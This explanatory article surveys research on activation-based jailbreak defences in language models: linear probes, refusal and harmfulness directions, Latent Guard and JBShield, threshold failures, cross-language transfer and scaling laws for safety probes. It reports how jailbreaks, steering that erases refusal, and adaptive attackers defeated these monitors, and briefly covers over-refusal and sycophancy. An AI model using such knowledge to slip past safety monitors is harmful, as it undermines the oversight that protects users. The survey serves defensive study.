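# How the internal signal of a harmful request differs between language models, and what that means for jailbreak defences

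## What does a jailbreak defence read inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model comply with a harmful request. It may place the request in a role-play, include a long argument for it, or add a string of odd characters that a search algorithm found.

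Many jailbreak defences check only text, by passing the prompt or the answer to a separate classifier. Others use the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt, which differ on average between harmful and harmless requests. This requires access to the model's internals, so most public research uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. If a team switches to another model, how much of such a defence it can keep depends on what these numbers are and how the defence turns them into a decision.

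### From a prompt to hidden states

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, describe what happens next in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to each token's list. Attention adds information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network adds the result of a calculation on that token's list alone. For token i at layer l:

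h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention(i, l) + feed-forward(i, l)

The vector h is called the hidden state, or activation, and the number of entries in it is the model's width. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Attention in these models only covers the current and earlier tokens, so a token's hidden state can carry information about everything before it but nothing after it. A defence that judges a whole request therefore has to read hidden states at the request's last token or later. There are still many to choose from. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers, so a 20-token prompt produces 560 hidden states and about two million numbers.

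Software also wraps the request in a chat template before a chat model receives it. The template is a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. A few important ones come after the request.

### From a hidden state to a score

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label, here harmful or harmless. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

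score = w·h + b

A sigmoid function then squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A probe score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) used a typical method. They ran 450 labelled English prompts through a model, took the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer, fitted a separate probe to each layer, and kept the layer whose probe did best in cross-validation. Each probe had more than 3,500 weights, so many different weight vectors fit the 450 examples equally well, and they penalised large weights to settle on one.

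A simpler method, which needs no fitting, is to subtract the average hidden state over a set of harmless requests from the average over a set of harmful ones. The result is a vector that points from harmless to harmful, called the difference-of-means direction. A detector can score a new prompt by how far its hidden state lies along that direction, or by the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

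Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a deployed defence also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a request. The threshold determines the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the defence flags. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would flag 10,000 of them.

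A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rate a service needs. Balani and Panda cite a test of ShieldGemma-9B, a guard model that Google trained to classify text. Its AUROC was 0.939, but it caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The gap was widest on harmless prompts worded like harmful ones.

### Harmfulness and refusal

For a while, researchers mostly treated the signal as a single direction in a model's hidden states. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average hidden state for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the one resulting vector that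 best controlled refusal. Adding this vector to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests (one declined to list the health benefits of yoga), and erasing it made them stop refusing harmful ones.

Arditi and colleagues derived the refusal direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, but chose it for its effect on refusal. Harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart on ordinary requests, because a chat model refuses nearly everything harmful and answers nearly everything else. Much of the later work treated the refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness as well.

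Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two signals by examining harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. They used the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and read hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At the end of the request, the hidden states mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model had accepted or refused it.

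The harmfulness direction comes from comparing the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request. The refusal direction comes from comparing those of refused and accepted requests at the end of the template. On Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1, while the hidden states of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

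Low similarity between the directions does not prove that they have different functions, and adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the task by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is the paper's best evidence that the directions have different functions, because adding them led to different answers to the same question.

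Adversarial suffixes (strings of odd characters) and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. A detector that reads the refusal signal at the end of the chat template could therefore miss a request that a detector reading the harmfulness signal a few tokens earlier would catch. Persuasive prompts were harder to detect, because some of them moved the harmfulness signal to the harmless side too.

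Later results make the separation look less clear. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction, read at the request, had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction read at a later position. When both were read at the request, the similarity was 0.977. The two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts at that position, so a high figure is almost guaranteed. Still, a reported "refusal direction" means little without the position at which it was read.

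A detector that reads a model's internal signal at the end of a request may partly be picking up how the sentence happens to end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a 2026 comparison of models from repeated training runs, found that the instruction's last token explained the harmfulness scores in 71 of 75 runs.

Refusal itself also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues, whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found families of directions that can control refusal. The single direction reported in 2024 is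 still a useful tool, though it describes refusal incompletely.

### Three ways to use the signal

The simplest defence is a probe that flags harmful requests. It computes a score from the hidden states while the model processes the prompt. If the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the request or sends it for review. The probe doesn't change the model, and it adds very little computation because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

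A second type of defence compares the prompt with stored vectors. Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built on their harmfulness signal, stores the average hidden states of 100 harmful prompts and of 100 harmless ones. It measures a new prompt's cosine similarity to both averages at every layer, and flags the prompt if its mean similarity to the harmful average is higher. Latent Guard caught 100% of successful template jailbreaks on both Llama models but 53.5% on Qwen2. It caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model.

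*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) stores two directions, one from harmless to harmful prompts and the other from plain harmful prompts to jailbreaks. Its detector flags a prompt only if the prompt matches both. The detector's accuracy averaged 0.95 across five models and nine kinds of attack.

The remaining type of defence, an intervention, changes activations so that the model answers differently. After JBShield flags a prompt, it adds the harmful direction to the hidden states and subtracts the jailbreak direction. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 2%. However, Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that the defence's reported robustness did not hold against an attacker who knew how it worked.

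Interventions also have false positives, which damage the model's answers. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a defence that bypasses any layer whose estimated jailbreak probability exceeds 0.7. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

### The settings that a defence has to fix

For each of these defences, developers choose a layer, a token position, a direction or weights, and a threshold. Three examples show how these choices differ.

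| Defence | Layer | Token position | Direction or weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Balani and Panda | The layer with the highest AUROC | Last token of the whole prompt | One fitted weight per number in the hidden state | None, since AUROC needs none |
| Latent Guard, by Zhao and colleagues | Average over all layers | Last token of the request | Two stored averages, from 100 prompts each | 0 |
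| JBShield, by Zhang and colleagues | For each direction, the layer where the two groups of prompts differ most | Last token of the whole prompt | Two stored directions, from 30 prompts per group | The value that maximises the detection rate minus the false-positive rate on calibration prompts |

Any of these may differ between models. Token position, the easiest to overlook, can change because each developer uses its own chat template. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares activations with the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) argues that a fixed choice of layers is fragile, because the most informative layers vary between models and even between prompts.

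Interventions also vary in strength. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) covers eight models and measures strength in units of each model's own average shift. Adding 1.5 units of a model's own refusal direction raised refusal in all eight, by amounts ranging from 0.04 to 0.39. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 0.02.

### A toy example

Suppose models have a width of only 2, and a probe fitted to model A has weights w = (2, −1) and constant b = −1. A harmful request produces the activation h = (1.5, 0.5) in model A. The score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.82. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the probe flags the request.

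Model B places the same request at (0.5, 1.5). The old probe gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, a probability of 0.18, so the request passes. The signal in Model B may be just as strong but lie in a different direction, in which case the defence needs new weights. For example, if the two coordinates are simply swapped, a probe with weights (−1, 2) scores the request at 1.5 again.

A threshold can fail even when the direction still separates harmful from harmless requests. If every request, harmful or harmless, scored 2 points lower in a model C than in model A, the harmful request would score −0.5, a probability of 0.38, which is below the threshold. Checking only AUROC after the switch would miss this failure, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores, which is unchanged. Raising b by 2 or lowering the threshold to match would be enough to fix it.

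Even this test is often impossible with real models, because their widths differ. Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B has a width of 4,096, while a probe for Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights. That leaves 512 numbers in each Aya hidden state with no weight to multiply them, so w·h is undefined. If the widths were equal, the sum could be computed, but the same coordinate can still play a different part in each model. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even within one model, different layers may encode similar concepts along different directions. Probes fitted separately to each layer or model can still be compared by their outputs, which refer to the same labels even though the probes' weights do not match.

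## Does a probe detect harm or only harmful-sounding wording?

The results of comparing probes from different models depend on the test prompts. If the harmful prompts mention bombs and malware while the harmless ones are about recipes, a probe can score almost perfectly by reacting to vocabulary. Any capable language model represents vocabulary in its hidden states, so every model will look equally good, however well it represents harm.

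In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) shows that an easy test can hide a probe's weaknesses. Schwarz fitted one probe to each of five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The Llama model and Qwen 2.5 7B were community versions with altered refusal behaviour. On widely used test prompts, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.996 to 0.999.

Schwarz then tried the same probes on 70 pairs of requests with a shared topic and similar form, where one request was harmful and the other legitimate. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. AUROC fell on this test, ranging from 0.701 for Llama to 0.860 for the larger Qwen. The gap between the best and worst of the five models grew from 0.003 on the easy test to 0.159 on the pairs. With only 70 pairs, some of the smaller differences could be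 due to chance, but the confidence intervals for the best and worst models do not overlap.

To check whether a probe detects harm or only harmful-sounding wording, researchers can train a classifier on the text alone and see whether the probe beats it. They can also test the probe on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, on minimal pairs, which differ only in the words that decide the label, or on prompts from a source not used in training.

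### Classifiers that see only the text

Many studies take their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that all the AdvBench prompts ended with punctuation, typically a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe that reads the last token of the request would be reading the full stop. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before fitting any probes.

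Prompt length is a weaker clue. Balani and Panda scored prompts from the same two datasets by token count and got an AUROC of 0.688.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate whether a prompt is harmful from how often its words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless training prompts. These classifiers don't use word order except within the short phrases. The probes, fitted to Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from their training datasets. Naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% for most combinations of datasets.

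The similar scores show that these datasets cannot be used to distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that relies on words, because either would score near 100%. The probes could therefore be of either kind.

Wang and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of the prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites into a different form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This suggests that much of what the probes had learned was how the requests were phrased.

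The rewrites were sometimes odd because GPT-4o had instructions to choose similar-sounding replacements ("launder money" became "lauder clothes"). The harmless training prompts also came from general instruction datasets, so they did little to train the probes to recognise harmless requests phrased like harmful ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what probes learn from this kind of training, but weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain.

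### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest is a dataset for identifying models that refuse too much. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

Published results on XSTest's harmless prompts conflict. Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of them, while Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2%. Llorente-Saguer tested probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Those probes separated three sets of harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless ones with average AUROCs of 0.975 to 0.998. The studies chose layers and combined token positions differently, so the gap may have several causes.

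The good results are also less impressive than they look. Schwarz trained two text-only classifiers on AdvBench and Alpaca, one using words and the other using short strings of characters. They separated AdvBench from XSTest's harmless prompts with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. Harmless prompts with alarming words are hard to classify only if the harmful prompts resemble them in other respects. AdvBench consists of direct instructions, while XSTest's prompts are mostly questions, so a classifier can also use the form of the prompt to separate them.

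### Unseen sources and thresholds that fail

A probe may do well on new prompts from its training datasets and then fail on prompts from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca together with one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on AdvBench and on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts. The Llama-3.1-70B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions caught 0.4% of the AdvBench prompts.

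One plausible explanation is that the training data paired harmful questions with harmless instructions. A probe could then learn to tell questions from instructions, and would classify AdvBench's instructions as harmless. Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench and Alpaca and got much better results on unseen sources, with an average AUROC of at least 0.961 on both HarmBench and JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests with matching harmless ones.

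The two studies also used different measures. Wang and colleagues report the share of prompts on the correct side of a fixed threshold. That share can drop sharply while AUROC stays high, as with model C in the toy example.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured both. They studied seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B-v1.5, an older open chat model, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat. Two of the safeguards were linear probes, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions. On Vicuna, the probes gave these results:

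| Test | Mid-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless prompts in JailbreakBench | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Harmful prompts blocked, with no attack | 89% | 21% |
| General instructions blocked (target 1%) | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts blocked | 26% | 7% |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts blocked | 15% | 1% |
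| Harmful prompts blocked, under an adaptive attack | 0% | 0% |

The second row is a useful control that few studies include. Both collections are harmless, so a probe that detects only harm should score near 0.5. The early-layer probe separated them better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. The mid-layer probe was much better at detecting harm, but it also responded to the source of a prompt.

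That response to the source may help explain why the threshold failed. It blocked about 2% of general instructions but 26% of harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. A service that tuned its probe on ordinary traffic could therefore block a much larger share of people who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons.

The mid-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful prompts when there was no attack, but none of 300 prompts from an attacker who knew about it. On Llama 2, the corresponding probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not count this as a success, because the 48 were requests for which the attack had found no prompt that evaded the probe, and only one of them had succeeded against Llama 2 with no defence.

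A defence reused on another model may not block the same share of harmful prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed retrained the probes for Llama 2, but their block rates still differed from those on Vicuna. With no attack, the early-layer probe blocked 21% of harmful prompts on Vicuna and 44% on Llama 2. Three safeguards that inspect only the prompt blocked the same share on both models under every kind of attack.

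Schwarz found a larger threshold failure on the 70 pairs. Each model's threshold was set to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench prompts. On the pairs, these thresholds caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of the 70 for Llama.

Yet the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. Both results can hold because typical scores differ between topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests in one pair score 5 and 3, and those in another pair score 9 and 7. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold classifies all four requests correctly. A threshold of 4 blocks the harmless request that scored 7, and a threshold of 8 misses the harmful one that scored 5.

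Choosing new thresholds on the matched pairs helped, but the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%. Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same data as the original probes. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The choice of fitting method also mattered on easier data. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a direction, with average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. At a 1% false-positive rate, the first caught 80% of harmful prompts and the second caught 71%. Among models with AUROCs above 0.96, the share caught differed by up to 34 percentage points.

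### The same probe in ten languages

Balani and Panda tested whether harder harmless prompts change the results across languages. They trained probes on English prompts only, for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, then applied them to machine translations in nine other languages. The easy test contrasted AdvBench with Alpaca. The hard test used XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 harmless prompts, where a classifier that saw only length had an AUROC of 0.534. (The paper at one point describes the 200 prompts as safe, which contradicts the harmful label it gives them and appears to be a slip.)

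| Language | Training data available | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source language | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
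| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On Qwen, the average drop from the easy test to the hard one was 0.003 in English, 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the medium-resource languages and 0.276 in the low-resource languages. The drops on Aya followed the same order. In Amharic, both probes performed close to chance.

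An easy test can hide a difference between models. In Hindi, the two probes had almost the same AUROC on the easy prompts, at 1.000 and 0.999, but on the hard ones Qwen's was 0.931 and Aya's was 0.980.

Translation quality, at least as measured by back-translation, does not explain why Telugu did so much worse than Arabic and Vietnamese. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The three languages had nearly the same score, but on Qwen the AUROC fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese.

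Another possible cause of the drop in AUROC is the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens. It splits some languages much more finely than others. Qwen's tokeniser produced about 1.1 tokens per English word for Mandarin and 8.2 for Telugu. Languages with more tokens per word tended to have larger drops in AUROC (r = 0.59 on Qwen and r = 0.72 on Aya).

This evidence from nine languages is only suggestive. The correlation was statistically significant on Aya (p = 0.029) but not on Qwen (p = 0.093). Hindi also doesn't fit the explanation well. Qwen's tokeniser splits it about as finely as Amharic, but the drop was only 0.069 for Hindi, compared with 0.416 for Amharic.

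### Evidence that probes read more than words

The language results are also evidence that probes detect more than wording. A word-count classifier trained on English would recognise almost nothing in Mandarin or Arabic, which use different scripts. The English-trained probes still had AUROCs of 0.961 to 0.974 in those languages on the hard test, so they must use something that the model represents similarly across languages. That could still be a topic, such as weapons, rather than harm itself.

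Schwarz's pairs test that possibility better because both requests in a pair share a topic. The two text-only classifiers that did well on AdvBench and XSTest had AUROCs of only 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, barely above guessing. The probes, trained on the same prompts, scored 0.701 to 0.860, so at least part of what they had learned went beyond the words in their training data.

However, the pairs still contain verbal clues. A word classifier trained on other matched pairs reached 0.955, while classifiers trained on activations reached 0.980 to 0.995. In another of Schwarz's comparisons, activations had no measurable advantage over text. A fair baseline therefore needs the same training examples as the probe.

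When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each dataset. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this knowledge. However, they report this test only for the original datasets, where word counts can also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it is uncertain how well the models would have judged the "make a bread" rewrites.

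Training on broader data may solve much of this problem. For three of the models, Schwarz fitted detectors to 3,008 requests from a collection with 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, using none of the 70 matched pairs. One method took the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, then corrected for the directions in which hidden states vary most. Its AUROC on those pairs was 0.945 to 0.974.

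The thresholds also carried over better. Schwarz set the thresholds for this method and a related one on other requests from the same collection. On the 70 pairs, the detectors caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of harmless ones. On three further sets of pairs, they blocked only 5% to 14% of harmless requests but caught 56% to 91% of harmful ones.

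## Is the signal clearer in larger models?

Within a model family, probes on larger models separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately and need fewer labelled examples. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, each doubling of the parameter count cut this error by about 25% for plain harmful requests and about 13% for requests inside a jailbreak.

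The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did best on Schwarz's matched pairs, an earlier hint that the signal may be clearer in larger models. But Schwarz tested only five models from three developers, too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of model family.

### A test hard enough to show a difference

Wu and Wei first tried 26 public safety datasets. They could also score a classifier that uses only words on 14 of them, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 on half of these 14 with 32 labelled examples, which left little room for a larger model to do better. None of the 14 had enough data to test how a probe performed beyond about 32,000 labels.

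They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million training labels and 36,000 test examples.

| Dataset | The same in both examples of a pair | Different |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | The form of the request and many of its words | The words that make it harmful |
| Jailbreak | The jailbreak text around the request, and a refusal after it | The request |
| Prompt injection | The e-mail, web page or tool output that contains the request, and a refusal after it | The request |
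| Truth | The subject of a factual statement | The answer, which is true or false |
| Sycophancy | The assistant's agreement with the user | Whether the user's claim is true |
| Policy violation | A piece of content | The policy clause shown with it |

For general harm, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote requests from 31 public collections and wrote a harmless version of each. For example, it paired a request about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes with one about which printer makes passable stage money. The median pair differs in seven words.

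Claude's writing habits could have revealed the labels. For example, it tended to use "never" in harmful requests and "own" in harmless ones. A program counted such words as Claude wrote, so that later pairs could use them on the other side. Wu and Wei then edited many of the remaining cases. "Never" still appeared on only the harmful side in 7,377 more pairs than on only the harmless side, but that is about 1.4% of all pairs.

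The jailbreak dataset puts the harmful and harmless requests of each pair into the same wrapper, either one of 257 public jailbreak templates or one of four encodings, such as replacing letters with digits. A probe therefore can't tell the two apart by recognising jailbreak text, and has to detect whether the request inside is harmful.

All 20 models are base models. Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on each, using ten training set sizes, from 32 to a million labels. The last-token probe is a linear probe that reads one layer at the end of the prompt. The all-layer probe follows a classifier that Anthropic developed for production use. It uses the hidden states of all layers to score every token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352. The results below are for the all-layer probe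 unless stated otherwise.

### How the error falls with size

With a million labels, the probe error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. When Wu and Wei plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the parameter count, the seven points lay close to a straight line:

log E(N) = log A − α · log N

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. Taking exponentials of both sides gives a power law:

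E(N) = A · N^(−α)

A is the fitted error of a model with one billion parameters, and α determines how quickly the error falls. For truth, the fit gave A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. All seven models were within 0.012 of the line.

The other datasets follow the same formula with different constants. The last three columns of this table show the formula's results for the exact parameter counts of three Qwen2.5 models.

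| Dataset | A | α | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Fitted error, 0.5B | Fitted error, 7B | Fitted error, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.87 | 0.199 | 0.113 | 0.071 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 0.75 | 0.154 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
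| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 0.172 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.89 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.064 |

The fitted error for jailbreaks on the 72B model is almost the same as for plain requests on the 0.5B model. Putting a request inside a jailbreak therefore raised the probe's error about as much as using a model nearly 150 times smaller.

Individual models can deviate from the fitted line. The largest gap on the jailbreak dataset was at 7B, where the measured error was 0.023 above the fitted error.

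For jailbreaks, each doubling of model size removes the same 13% of the remaining error. The fitted AUROC rises from 0.80 at 0.5B to 0.89 at 7B and 0.93 at 72B, with smaller gains per doubling because there is less error left to remove. Wu and Wei also fitted formulas that allow for a minimum error that no increase in size can remove. The fitted minimum was zero for five of the datasets and at most 0.002 for policy violation. They did not test models larger than 72B, so this result may not hold for them.

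### Size compared with family

Wu and Wei fitted the same law to results for truth in four more model families. The last column gives the value from each family's formula for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Family | Sizes tested | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Fitted error at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Four, 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 0.057 |
| Gemma-4 | Four, E2B to 31B | 0.79 | 0.072 |
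| Qwen2.5 | Seven, 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 0.094 |
| OLMo-3 | Two, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.106 |
| Ministral-3 | Three, 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 0.086 |

Model size is a poor predictor of error when a team switches model families. An 8B model on the Qwen3.5 line would have about the same error that Wu and Wei measured on Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times larger.

The rates for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are uncertain because the models tested differ so little in size. Wu and Wei tested the effect of a narrow size range by fitting the law to parts of the Qwen2.5 family. Pairs of neighbouring sizes gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57, where a negative value means that the larger model did worse. The estimates settled at around 0.2 once the fit included about four sizes and the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. The general trend is much more certain, because the fitted error fell with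 size in all 30 combinations of dataset and family, for both kinds of probe.

It is less clear why the error is lower in larger models. The number of layers does not seem to be the reason, although larger models usually have more of them, which gives the all-layer probe more to read. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, and the last-token probe works best at nearly the same layer in each, yet the 7B model has the lower error. Wu and Wei found three such pairs with equal numbers of layers. In each pair, the larger model had the lower error on all six datasets, and the average difference was about what the law predicts.

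Width is harder to rule out, because it grows with parameter count and predicted the error of models left out of the fit about as well. The amount of training matters too. The last-token probe's error on truth for OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model, with no change in size. A family's size trend could therefore partly reflect differences in how long or how well its developer trained each model.

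### How many labels a probe needs

With very few labels, a probe on any of these models is close to guessing. As the number of labels grows, its error levels off near E(N), and this happens sooner in larger models. Wu and Wei therefore wrote the error as E(N) plus some share of the gap between E(N) and 0.5. The share that remains after D labels is:

share remaining = D₀ / (D + D₀)

The constant D₀ is the number of labels that closes half the gap. On truth, it was about 8,200 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 240 for Qwen2.5-72B. Across the seven sizes it fell roughly in proportion to the square root of N, so Wu and Wei replaced it with B/√N, where B is one constant for the whole family. Putting this into the formula and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by √N gives the label law:

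E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

A model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap.

For truth on Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400. With 1,000 labels, the 7B model (7.62 billion parameters) has an E(N) of 0.096 and a D√N of about 2,760. The share remaining is 3,400 / (3,400 + 2,760) = 0.55, so the error is 0.096 + (0.5 − 0.096) × 0.55, or about 0.32. With the same number of labels, the 72B model has an E(N) of 0.058 and a share remaining of 0.285, so its error is about 0.18.

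These figures are approximate. For truth, the law's predictions typically differed from the measured Qwen2.5 errors by 0.03, and by 0.115 in the worst case. The probe on the 72B model reached an error of 0.15 with about 790 labels, which is better than the calculation suggests.

For jailbreaks, B is 2,135. With 1,000 labels, the same calculation gives an error of 0.28 for the 7B model and 0.16 for the 72B model. The measured curves are consistent with the 72B figure.

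For general harm, the formula is badly off. With B = 112, it gives an error of 0.04 for the 7B model at 1,000 labels, when the measured error was about 0.10. The real error falls more gradually as labels are added. Wu and Wei have a version of the law for this, with an extra constant g for steepness:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

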